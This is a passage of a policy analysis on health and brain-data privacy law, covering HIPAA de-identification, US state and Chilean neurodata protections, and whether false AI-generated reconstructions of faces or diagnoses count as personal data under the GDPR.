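The main advantage of HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove is that it's easy to follow. But it doesn't address what an attacker can work out from the remaining data. It doesn't name DNA sequences, and a note can pass even though its remaining details point to one patient. A hospital can't rely on the list if it actually knows the remaining information could identify someone, but it may not have checked.

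An expert can take new attacks into account, for example by running a current language model on a sample of the notes or trying to restore the face in a defaced scan. The second route is therefore better suited to a time when generative models are strong, if the expert does this testing and repeats it when attacks improve. NIH's draft policy would accept either route for genomic data, but would also require that neither archive staff nor later users can readily identify the participants.

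HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't apply to a customer who posts a disease-risk score online, or to a company that sells headsets that record brain activity.

In 2024 Colorado and California became the first US states to add brain data to their consumer privacy laws. Colorado's law covers biological data, including brain data, that a company uses or intends to use for identification, so this part of the law might not apply to a company that decoded the inner speech of someone whose identity it already knew. California's definition has no such condition, but it excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data. Both laws apply mainly to businesses, but most of the brain recordings that researchers have decoded came from universities and hospitals.

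Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain recordings. Deletion is a suitable remedy because future decoders may extract more from the same recordings than current ones can.

### Is a false reconstruction personal data?

Under the GDPR, inaccurate reconstructed data about a person is often still personal data. The law covers information relating to a person, true or not. It gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, which would be pointless if false data didn't count. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script relate to the candidate, and such comments can be mistaken.

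If a language model fills a gap in a named patient's record with the wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis is still personal data about her. The invented face that people shared with the name Steve Grove is probably personal data too. By attaching the name, they made a claim about real men, even though nobody had used those men's photographs to create the picture.

An invented face without a name is a harder case. If the rest of the photograph shows a recognisable tattoo or house, the picture still relates to the hidden person, and the invented face is false information about them. If nothing else identifies anyone, the face may not be personal data about the hidden person. A stranger who resembles the face could argue that viewers will identify them from it. That argument seems strong only after people have started to accuse the stranger, so the law may help only once the harm has begun.

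Correction, the usual remedy, can also expose private information. To correct a false face or diagnosis, a person may have to reveal the true one, which the cover or redaction was meant to hide. Having the picture or text deleted is safer, though it may be hard to find every copy.

The GDPR separates the two harms of reconstruction fairly well. Its duty to keep data secure addresses the exposure of true information about a person, and its duty to keep data accurate addresses false information attributed to them. An organisation that adds more noise to its records may better meet the security duty, while a user of those records may breach the accuracy duty by presenting a guess as fact.

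Regulators have also objected directly to false images. On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities from around the world published a joint statement raising concerns about AI systems that create realistic pictures and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. They were especially worried about children, according to EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). Their concerns apply whether or not the picture is accurate. The statement creates no new legal duties, but it indicates what many regulators are likely to investigate.

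Lawmakers can also ban a use. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the EU's AI Act that include a ban on "nudifier" apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). These apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a naked one and invent nearly all of the body they show, so a law that protected people only from accurate reconstructions would almost never apply to them.
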